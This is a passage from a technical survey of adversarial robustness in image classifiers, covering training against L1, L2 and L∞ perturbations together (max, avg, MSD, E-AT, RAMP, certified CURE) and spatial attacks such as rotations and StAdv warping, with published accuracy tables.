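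Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, connected this to a 2009 result by Xu and colleagues on support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to leave a wide margin between classes. Under mild conditions, training one on worst-case changes to the data is equivalent to solving

$$\min_{w,b}\; c\,\|w\|+\sum_i \max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

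where w holds the weights, b is a constant added to the score, and c grows with the size of the changes. The norm that penalizes the weights is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. An L∞ attack therefore calls for a penalty on the sum of the weights, and an L1 attack for a penalty on the largest weight.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on a detector of malicious PDF files and on a spam filter that checked emails for 200 words, a few of which the attacker added or removed. In both cases, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) gives a formula for a related case, a model that predicts a number from s features with weight 1 each. An L∞ attack of strength r adds r²s² to the expected squared error, while an L1 attack of the same strength adds r², however many features the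 model uses.

A model can still be robust to both attacks if the classes are far enough apart, because one set of weights can then keep both the sum and the largest weight within the required limits.

### When a robust model ignores real changes

Training for robustness can also cause errors when the perturbation set is too large. The attacks above are supposed to preserve the true label, but if some allowed changes alter it, a model trained to give the same answer across the whole set will be wrong on them. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call this failure excessive invariance in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. One of their examples is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so small L∞ changes have almost no effect on the classifier.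 However, an attacker can make a 1 and a 4 that look clearly different to people but become identical after this step, so the classifier gives them the same label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that choosing a better radius can't fully solve the problem, because the Lp size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters what an image shows. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original photograph. People could not see the noise. A model whose output is constant within that radius gives the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch. If the radius is smaller, training no longer guarantees that the model will withstand harmless changes as large as the noise. A distance measure that always put images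 of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this, but they proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

They measured the effect on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each digit, their program looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within an L∞ limit. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the handmade ones.

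The researchers tested a model mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade edits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it defines accuracy by the original label, even when people no longer see that digit.

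A limit of 0.4 is very large, given that changes of 0.5 can turn any MNIST image uniformly grey. By contrast, the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is well below the changes of 25/255 that reliably misled people in work cited by Tramèr and colleagues. But on MNIST, even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these edits than an ordinary network. A network trained at 0.2 was also worse than an ordinary one on edits of 0.3 or more, so its insensitivity extended beyond the changes it had trained on.

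The dataset is part of the cause. The number of bright pixels should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even after L∞ changes of 0.4. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the models closer to people's judgements, though those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Whether the conflict is unavoidable

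The simplest argument that robustness to one attack need not conflict with robustness to another comes from human vision. If people give an image the same label after every allowed L∞ change, L1 change and small rotation, then their labelling is a classifier that resists all three, so no theorem can rule out such a classifier for those images and attack sizes. The argument assumes that people are that robust, which is hard to test because nobody can attack human vision with full access to its workings, as researchers do with networks. But everyday experience with faint noise and slightly tilted pictures supports the assumption at the attack sizes researchers usually use.

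Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current models learn superficial statistics that behave like the features in the example. A referee who reviewed the paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, doubted that this explanation was sufficient, because the conflict in the experiments looked smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

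Even within their own task, the conflict depends on the attack sizes and the type of classifier. For α = 2, p₀ of about 0.977 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh lowered the L∞ limit from 2η to 1.5η and raised the L1 limit from 2 to 3. They then considered

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0)+\sum_{i=1}^d\tfrac{2}{\sqrt d}\,x_i\Big)$$

For an unaltered +1 input, x₀ usually contributes 3 and the weak features contribute about 4. The L1 attacker can turn the 3 into −3, which leaves a total of about 1. The L∞ attacker can lower the weak features' contribution by 6, which also leaves about 1. The classifier's error is at most 35% even if the attacker picks the better attack for each input. No linear classifier gets below 50%, because it can't cap the influence of x₀, so at these attack sizes the conflict between the two kinds of robustness comes from using a linear classifier.

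In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that every CIFAR-10 test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 0.220 in L∞ distance, about seven times the usual attack limit. They also proved that if all examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. It assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible example. This works because an altered input stays within r of its original and at least r away from every example of another class.

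Yang and colleagues point out that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation, because x₀ is sometimes wrong and the weak features can take any value. This weakens the case for an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and L∞ robustness, but it doesn't settle whether robustness to one attack conflicts with robustness to another. Without noise, one class in the worked example is the single point (1, 0.03, …, 0.03) and the other is (−1, −0.03, …, −0.03). These points are 2 apart in L∞ distance and 602 apart in L1 distance, so a classifier could resist either L∞ changes just under 1 or L1 changes just under 301. But subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of the first point gives (1, −0.03, …, −0.03), and so does adding 2 to x₀ of the second. Robustness to both attacks requires that no L∞-altered image of one class coincides with an L1-altered image of another. Yang and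 colleagues measured only L∞ distances, which aren't enough to rule this out.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) considers two classes that lie on spheres with the same centre. The best boundary for L2 is the sphere halfway between them. For L∞, the paper uses the boundary whose points are equally far from both classes in L∞ distance, and proves that it comes very close to the inner sphere. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 10,000 dimensions, the paper's formula puts this boundary within an L2 distance of 0.008 of the inner sphere, while the halfway sphere stays 0.15 from both classes.

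They conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, but their example does not support this under their own definition of robustness, the smallest distance from any data point to the boundary. At their closest, the two spheres are 0.003 apart in L∞ distance, so no boundary can guarantee more than 0.0015. The halfway sphere guarantees that much, so it is optimal in both norms. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) likewise found that a curved boundary's robustness can be nearly identical across norms on one data distribution and very different on another.

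If a classifier robust to several attacks exists for natural images, the difficulty is learning it. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) attributes the conflict between L1 and L∞ robustness to a model's limited capacity. But the CIFAR-10 networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, which points to poor generalization instead. The same problem appears with a single norm. Under L∞ attacks, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 43.5% accurate on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to poor generalization and stresses the amount of training data.

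Later theory treats the conflict as a matter of degree. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) write the union error for two norms as the higher of the two separate errors plus the share of inputs on which only the other attack succeeds. If each attack fools a model on half the inputs, union accuracy is 50% when the halves coincide and 0% when they do not overlap. The formula measures the conflict in a given model but does not explain it.

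Jiang and colleagues also report that a CIFAR-10 network trained for provable L∞ robustness had provable L2 robustness on only 6.0% of images, and that one trained for provable L2 robustness had no provable L∞ robustness. Part of that gap may reflect the limits of the proof methods, as with the provable results in the previous section. Training on both norms raised provable union accuracy.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies a related conflict between resisting attacks and performing well on new data in which a misleading feature no longer predicts the label. In its simplified model of adversarial training, the outcome depends on how clearly the features separate the classes. Training on L∞ perturbations can improve both kinds of robustness when the data is moderately biased, and the benefit can persist even when the bias is strong if the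 core feature separates the classes clearly enough.

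## Training against several norms at once

The most direct way to protect a network against several norms is to attack it with all of them during training. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two versions of this. Both run a separate attack for each norm on every training image. "Max" then trains only on the altered image with the highest loss, while "avg" trains on all of them:

$$\text{max:}\;\; \max_{p}\,\max_{\delta\in B_p} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\qquad\qquad \text{avg:}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\,\max_{\delta\in B_p} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

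Here B_p is the Lp ball for norm p and n is the number of norms. Max is meant to improve union accuracy, and avg is meant to improve average accuracy. With three norms, either one takes about three times as much compute as adversarial training on a single norm.

### Why L1 attacks are hard to build

Both versions need a fast, strong attack for every norm, and none existed for L1. Each PGD step is the change of a fixed size that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. For L∞, that step moves every pixel value by the same amount. For L2, it moves each value in proportion to its gradient. For L1, it changes only the value with the largest gradient, because a unit of change to any value adds the same amount to the L1 norm. Ten steps on a CIFAR-10 image therefore alter at most ten of its 3,072 values.

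Tramèr and Boneh's attack, SLIDE (sparse L1 descent), changes many values per step:

1. Compute the gradient, and ignore any value that is already 0 or 1 and that the step would push out of range.
2. Keep the values with the largest gradients, for example the top 1%, which is about 31 values.
3. Move all of these by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the L1 limit, reduce every value's change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total fits. With a limit of 6, changes of 5, 3 and 1 become 4, 2 and 0.

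SLIDE raised the loss far more than the one-value version and more than the L1 attack from Kang and colleagues' transfer study. It was competitive with EAD, a slower optimization attack. When training used a fixed share of values in step 2, the network overfit to that share. Tramèr and Boneh therefore drew the share at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack, and used 20 steps instead of 10.

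L1 training can still fail badly. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a similar L1 attack. The network had 69.1% accuracy against that attack, but 7.9% once they added two L1 attacks that don't use gradients.

### What max and avg achieve

Tramèr and Boneh tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and L1 changes of up to 7.84, which are smaller than the customary limits:

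| Trained against | Unaltered | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, avg | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If robustness to L∞ attacks and robustness to L1 attacks did not conflict, one network could match both specialists, with 71.0% accuracy against L∞ and 66.2% against L1. Its union accuracy could then reach 66.2%. Max reached 61.1%, about five points below that benchmark. Better training might improve the specialists too, so union accuracy above 66.2% may be possible.

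The max network misclassifies mostly the same images under both attacks. Based on the figures in the table, it classifies only 6% of images correctly under one attack but not the other. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

### Thresholds that hide the gradient

On MNIST the same methods did much worse. The perturbation limits were 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. Networks trained on only one of these norms reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy, respectively, against attacks in that norm, so a single network that matched all three could have had a union accuracy of up to 71.8%. Avg training reached 49.9% and max training 52.4%.

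Part of the cause is gradient masking, which Tramèr and Boneh traced to the first layer of the L∞-trained network. Nearly all of its filters had very small weights. Three had a single large weight each, and these acted as thresholds of the form

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(x-0.3)\big)\quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(x-0.7)\big)$$

where x is a pixel value and α a positive constant. The first outputs zero for any pixel up to 0.3 and rises after that.

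Most MNIST pixels are black (0) or white (1). An L∞ attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither crosses the filter's thresholds. The filter is therefore a real defence against L∞ changes. An L1 attacker with a limit of 10 can turn ten black pixels fully white, and an L2 attacker with a limit of 2 can do the same to four. Both can easily cross the thresholds, but PGD fails to find these attacks. The filter's output is flat at a black pixel, so its gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which pixels to change.

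Attacks that look only at the network's answers don't need the gradient. The table compares L2 PGD with one of these, the Boundary Attack:

| Trained against | L2 PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| L2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| All three norms, max | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

When measured only with PGD, the L∞-trained network resists L2 changes better than the network trained on them. It also has a lower training loss against L1 and L2 PGD than the networks trained on those attacks. Thresholds therefore minimise the PGD training loss better, and the L2-trained network is robust only because its training settled on a solution with a higher loss. When the training mix includes L∞ attacks, the network learns thresholds, and the L1 and L2 PGD attacks used in training then fail to expose its weakness to those norms. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training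 on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences, but expected both to require a lot of computation.

### One norm per batch, or every norm at every step

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to draw one norm at random for each batch of images and run only that norm's attack. Madaan and colleagues introduced this as stochastic adversarial training (SAT) in 2021. It takes about as much computation as training on a single norm, but most batches don't include the attack the network is most vulnerable to.

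Maini and colleagues tried to improve the attack instead. In max, each attack searches its own ball without using what the others find. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs one attack that tries a step in every norm at each iteration and keeps the most damaging:

```
inputs: image x, label y, network f
        radius ε_p and step size α_p for each p in {1, 2, ∞}

δ ← 0
repeat T times:
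    g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
    for each p in {1, 2, ∞}:
        v_p ← steepest step of size α_p in norm p, given g
        δ_p ← projection of (δ + v_p) onto the Lp ball of radius ε_p
    δ ← whichever δ_p gives the highest loss at x + δ_p
return δ
```

The attack can start with an L∞ step and switch to L1 when an L1 step would raise the loss more. It projects every candidate onto one of the three balls, so the result always lies in one of them. All three candidates use the same gradient, and checking a candidate's loss takes less computation than computing a gradient, so MSD takes about twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training rather than three times.

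On MNIST, MSD had a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg. These tests used a wider range of attacks than Tramèr and Boneh's. When the same MSD network was tested with a set of attacks closer to theirs and no random restarts, its union accuracy was 65.2%. The MSD network had fewer threshold filters, and Maini and colleagues observed that varying the number of pixels per L1 step also reduced masking. MSD was also easier to tune. About 40% of the settings they tried for it gave a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of the settings for max gave more than 40%.

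On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 0.03 and the customary L1 and L2 limits, Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. When Croce and Hein trained the methods themselves at the customary limits, MSD no longer led max (43.9% against 44.0%). Maini and colleagues' max network was especially weak against L1 attacks (39.4%, compared with 48.6% in Croce and Hein's test), which suggests that the problem was the L1 attack used in training, not the max method itself.

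### Leaving out L2

Croce and Hein's extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) reduces computation by leaving out L2 and attacking each batch with either L1 or L∞. It relies on the convex-hull result described earlier, which shows that an affine classifier robust to L1 changes of 12 and L∞ changes of 8/255 is also robust to L2 changes of about 0.61, more than the customary limit of 0.5. For deep networks this is a rule of thumb, but E-AT networks resist L2 attacks about as well as networks trained on all three norms.

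For training from scratch, choosing between the two norms at random works well. For short fine-tuning, E-AT favours the norm on which the network is currently doing worse:

$$P(\text{attack with } p)=\frac{e_p}{e_1+e_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}$$

where e_p is the running error rate under attack p. If the network fails on 90% of L1-altered images and 50% of L∞-altered ones, about 64% of batches get the L1 attack. Training already produces these error rates, so the rule needs no extra attacks.

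E-AT can also convert an existing network that is robust in one norm into one that is robust in several. Three epochs (passes through the training data) are enough on CIFAR-10, and one is enough on ImageNet. Croce and Hein raised the union accuracy of a very large L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, with limits of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1, a small vision transformer's union accuracy rose from 2.7% to 26.7%, while its clean and L∞ accuracy each fell by about five points. Starting from a network with no adversarial training gave poor results.

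Whether the shortcut works depends on the perturbation limits. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) raised the L2 limit to 1.5, far above 0.61. E-AT's union accuracy was then 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for max, and E-AT was weakest against L2 attacks. Croce and Hein's condition for dropping L2 isn't met at that limit, so the result shows where the method stops applying more than it shows a flaw in it.

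### Training with a single attack step

These methods typically run ten or more attack steps before each weight update. Using one step would need far less computation, but single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, which *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) describes as a network's sudden loss of robustness on test images.

In 2021 Sriramanan and colleagues proposed a penalty against this, called nuclear-norm adversarial training. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, gives its loss as

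$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})-f(x)\big\|_*$$

where x_adv is the image after one attack step from a random start. For a batch of images, the differences between the two outputs form a matrix with one row per image. The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of that matrix's singular values, which is large when the attack changes the outputs a lot and in many independent directions. The weight λ needs care: the usual value of 4 suits about ten classes, but with more classes training collapsed, and *SORA* used 1.

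NCAT (Sriramanan et al., 2022) extends this approach to L1, L2 and L∞ together, still using only single-step attacks. Each update takes two gradient computations, one for the attack and one for the weights, compared with eleven when the attack has ten steps. NCAT therefore needs roughly a fifth of the computation of ordinary adversarial training.

### Keeping robustness while adding more

Fine-tuning a network on a new norm damages the robustness it already has. Jiang and Singh found that an L∞-trained network lost much of its L∞ robustness after one epoch of either training on L1 attacks or E-AT. Their method, RAMP, has two parts meant to limit such losses.

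One part is logit pairing, where logits are a network's scores for the labels. RAMP attacks each image in both L∞ and L1, then picks out the images that the network still classifies correctly under the L∞ attack. For those images it penalizes any gap between the outputs on the two altered versions:

$$L=L_{\max}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in\gamma}\sum_j p^{(i)}_{\infty,j}\,\log\frac{p^{(i)}_{\infty,j}}{p^{(i)}_{1,j}}$$

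L_max is the loss from taking the max over the two norms, γ is the set of images the network still classifies correctly after the L∞ attack, n_c is the number of images in γ, and p_{∞,j} and p_{1,j} are the probabilities the network gives label j on the L∞ and L1 versions of an image. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 80% on the L∞ version and 30% on the L1 version, the penalty moves the two probabilities closer together. The penalty leaves out images the network misclassifies after the L∞ attack, because their outputs aren't worth copying.

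The other part, gradient projection, aims to recover some clean accuracy. In each epoch, RAMP starts from the same weights and makes two updates, one from ordinary training and one from adversarial training. For each layer, it scales the ordinary update by the cosine of the angle between the two, or discards the ordinary update if the cosine is negative. It then combines the result with the adversarial update in equal parts to get the new weights. Gradient projection adds about 6 seconds to a 78-second epoch on a small network. In a test with L∞ training alone, it raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%.

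Like E-AT, RAMP trains against only two norms, but it chooses them based on the volume of their balls. At the usual perturbation limits, it chooses L1 and L∞. When the L2 limit is 1.5, it chooses L2 and L∞, and it reached a union accuracy of 37.1% in that setting.

### The methods at the same limits

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limits (12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞). All the networks are 18-layer ResNets trained from scratch. Jiang and Singh ran RAMP and took the other accuracies from Croce and Hein. The table also gives the training time per epoch relative to adversarial training on one norm, calculated from the timings in the two papers.

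| Method | Cost | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random norm (SAT) | 1.1 | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| Avg | 3.2 | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Max | 3.1 | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 2.0 | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 1.1 | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 2.0 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 |
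| RAMP, λ = 5 | 2.0 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

Training on several norms matters much more than which of the better methods is used. The best network that Croce and Hein trained on one norm had a union accuracy of only 22.1%. RAMP leads max, a method five years older, by 0.6 points, and repeated runs of either method vary by about that much. The progress over those years was mainly in reducing the compute needed for training. RAMP matches max with two thirds of the compute and has slightly higher clean accuracy. E-AT uses a third of the compute, but its union accuracy is about two points lower.

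Reconciling the norms better would also add little to union accuracy. Croce and Hein's L∞ specialist had 48.1% accuracy against L∞ attacks, the lowest of the three specialists' scores. A network that matched all three specialists could therefore reach a union accuracy of at most 48.1%, and RAMP is 3.5 points below that. Robustness to L∞ changes is now the main limit on union accuracy at these settings.

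Larger networks and more data help more than changing the method does. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the very large CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein used, RAMP reached 53.3% and E-AT 51.6%. On ImageNet, RAMP reached 29.1% and E-AT 23.4% with the small vision transformer, although Croce and Hein reported 26.7% for E-AT on that network. RAMP did better than E-AT there only against L1 attacks, and its clean, L∞ and L2 accuracies were all lower.

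### Attacks and corruptions outside the three norms

Training on several norms also gives some protection against changes outside those norms. Jiang and Singh tested larger CIFAR-10 networks on six attacks absent from training: altering at most nine pixels, adding optimized fog, snow or Gabor noise (a striped texture), warping the image, and altering its JPEG encoding. They also measured accuracy on common corruptions, which are random degradations such as blur and noise.

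| Trained with | Common corruptions | Unseen attacks, average | Unseen attacks, union |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 78.2 | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| L2 only | 77.2 | 47.5 | 16.2 |
| L∞ only | 73.4 | 46.2 | 19.1 |
| E-AT | 71.5 | 49.4 | 21.9 |
| Max | 71.0 | 49.6 | 24.4 |
| RAMP | 75.5 | 50.9 | 26.1 |

Average accuracy hardly changes, but union accuracy rises from 19.1% for the best single-norm network to 26.1% for RAMP. Training on several norms mostly helps against the attacks a network handles worst. Against snow, the L1-trained network had 22.9% accuracy and RAMP had 40.2%. An attacker who can choose among these six attacks still succeeds against RAMP on nearly three quarters of images.

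Jiang and Singh say RAMP has superior "universal robustness", a term that includes robustness to corruptions, but their corruption results only partly support this. On the larger network, RAMP beats the other multi-norm methods but does worse than L1 or L2 training alone. On a smaller network, the max method had 75.1% accuracy on corrupted inputs and RAMP had 74.3%. A method designed for corruptions reached 91.1%, but its union accuracy on the unseen attacks was zero.

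Croce and Hein had found the same pattern with a different list of eight attacks, which included visible patches and frames. E-AT had a union accuracy of 15.9%, max had 15.3%, and the best single-norm network had 8.6%. Scores from the two lists are not comparable, even for attacks with the same name, because the strength of each attack affects the result as much as its type. An L∞-trained network had 7.3% accuracy against Croce and Hein's few-pixel attack and 55.5% against Jiang and Singh's version.

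### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use other datasets or limits, so none of their results can be compared directly with RAMP's 53.3%. *S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a regularizer based on second-order statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two other sets of limits, one with L∞ lowered to 2/255 and one with L2 raised to 1.5. Networks trained from scratch with RAMP alone had reached 59.1% at the first set and 37.1% at the second.

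*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) changes the architecture. It combines several expert networks taken from a curve that connects trained networks in weight space, and a router controls how they are used for each input. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100 it was 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD. These gains of three to four points are larger than RAMP's 0.7-point lead over MSD in the CIFAR-10 table, though all the CIFAR-100 scores are low.

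Some published union accuracies are too high. *Generalist++* (2025) lists "union" scores of 55.67% and 60.68% for two CIFAR-10 networks tested on L∞ and L2, but each score is exactly the average of that network's accuracies on the two norms. True union accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies, which is 46.24% for one network and 53.29% for the other.

Training on several norms has not become standard practice. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench ranking and found that their worst-case accuracy across norms averaged 23.5 points below their L∞ accuracy. The L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

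### Guarantees for several norms

All the accuracies so far were measured by running attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them. Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove. Jiang and colleagues extended it to several norms with a family of methods called CURE.

The basic tool is interval bound propagation. For each pixel, the program passes a range through the network instead of a single value, covering every value the attacker could choose. Each layer turns input ranges into output ranges, so every label ends up with a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score for the correct label is above the highest score for every other label, no allowed change can make the network misclassify that image. The ranges are usually wider than what the attacker can achieve, so a network can be robust on an image even when the program can't prove it.

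CURE trains on L2 and L∞ using ideas adapted from adversarial training. Its Joint, Max and Random versions correspond to avg, max and a random choice of norm. CURE-Scratch and CURE-Finetune add a form of logit pairing that aligns the score ranges for the two norms. CURE-Scratch also uses gradient projection, and CURE-Finetune starts from an L∞-certified network. To keep the ranges narrow, training computes them only for a small box around an altered image, not for the whole ball. The training loss therefore does not guarantee robustness, which a separate verification program must prove after training.

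The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for limits of 8/255 (L∞), 0.5 (L2) and 1 (L1). Union here means the share of test images on which the program proved robustness in all three norms:

| Certified training | Unaltered | Provable L∞ | Provable L2 | Provable L1 | Provable union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
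| CURE-Random | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

For 29.3% of test images, no change within any of the three balls can make the fine-tuned network give a wrong label, whatever attack is used. The 25.8% reported in the abstract for CIFAR-10 is the gain over L∞-only training, not an accuracy.

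CURE-Finetune misclassifies six in ten unaltered images, while the RAMP networks above misclassify fewer than two in ten. The L1 limit is also a twelfth of the usual one, and the network has only seven layers. On MNIST, where certified training works much better, the CURE-Scratch network was provably robust in all three norms on 70.5% of images, with a clean accuracy of 98.0%, at limits of 0.3, 1 and 2 for L∞, L2 and L1. On Tiny-ImageNet the simple Random version did best, with 23.5%, at an L∞ limit of only 1/255.

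## Rotations, translations and warping

Tilting a photograph by a few degrees hardly affects what it shows, but it changes many pixel values greatly because every edge moves. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) rotated, shifted and rescaled every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and found that none of the altered images fell within the usual Lp limits. Lp training therefore doesn't guarantee protection against such changes, and researchers have built separate attacks and defences for them.

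Some spatial attacks rotate and shift the whole image, which takes three numbers to describe. Others warp it by moving every pixel separately, which takes thousands.

### Rotating and shifting

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated each image by an angle θ around its centre and then shifted it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to (u′, v′), where

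$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v$$

With θ = 30°, δu = 3 and δv = 0, a pixel at (10, 0) moves to about (11.7, 5). Such positions usually fall between pixels, so the program uses bilinear interpolation to blend the four nearest values. It fills any empty corners with black.

They allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 24 on ImageNet. They searched this range in three ways. A gradient attack took 200 PGD steps on the three numbers. A worst-of-10 attack tried ten random combinations and kept the most damaging. A grid search tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks:

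| Dataset | Unaltered | Gradient | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

For rotations and translations, ten random guesses lower accuracy more than 200 gradient steps do. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks, and on MNIST also large flat areas. A gradient search stops at a nearby peak, which is often a low one. L∞ attacks do not have this problem, since PGD runs from different starting points reach similar losses. The researchers suspect that the low peaks are such an obstacle because the attack has so few parameters. Having so few also means that exhaustive search takes little compute. Other researchers later tried a finer grid of about 7,500 combinations, which lowered accuracy only slightly further.

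Rotations lower accuracy more than shifts on CIFAR-10. An attacker searching a grid of shifts alone leaves 66.2% accuracy, while one searching a grid of rotations alone leaves 24.7%. Accuracy still fell to 6.6% when the researchers padded the images so that no edges were cut off, so cropping is not the main cause. Even without an attacker, one random rotation and shift lowered accuracy to 60.9%.

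### Warping

StAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gives every pixel i its own displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ). The pixel takes the value that the original image has at the displaced position, again blended from the four nearest pixels:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}^{(i)}=\sum_{q\in N(i)}x^{(q)}\,\big(1-|u_i+\Delta u_i-u_q|\big)\big(1-|v_i+\Delta v_i-v_q|\big)$$

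Here N(i) is the set of those four pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and so 2,048 displacement values. A grid with only two choices for each value would contain 2²⁰⁴⁸ warps, which rules out grid search. But the formula gives a gradient with respect to the displacements, and StAdv uses it to minimize

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N'(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

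L_adv falls as the score of a chosen wrong label approaches the highest other score. The other term keeps the warp smooth by adding a penalty whenever a pixel p moves differently from one of its neighbours N′(p). The constant τ, usually 0.05, balances the two terms. Shifting the whole image adds no penalty, however far it moves, because the penalty depends only on differences in movement between neighbours.

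People found the warps hard to spot. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers an original ImageNet-style photograph beside its warped version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

StAdv penalizes warping but sets no limit on it. The elastic attack in Kang and colleagues' transfer study does set one. It starts from a field W that assigns a displacement to every pixel, and smooths it with a bell-shaped filter G:

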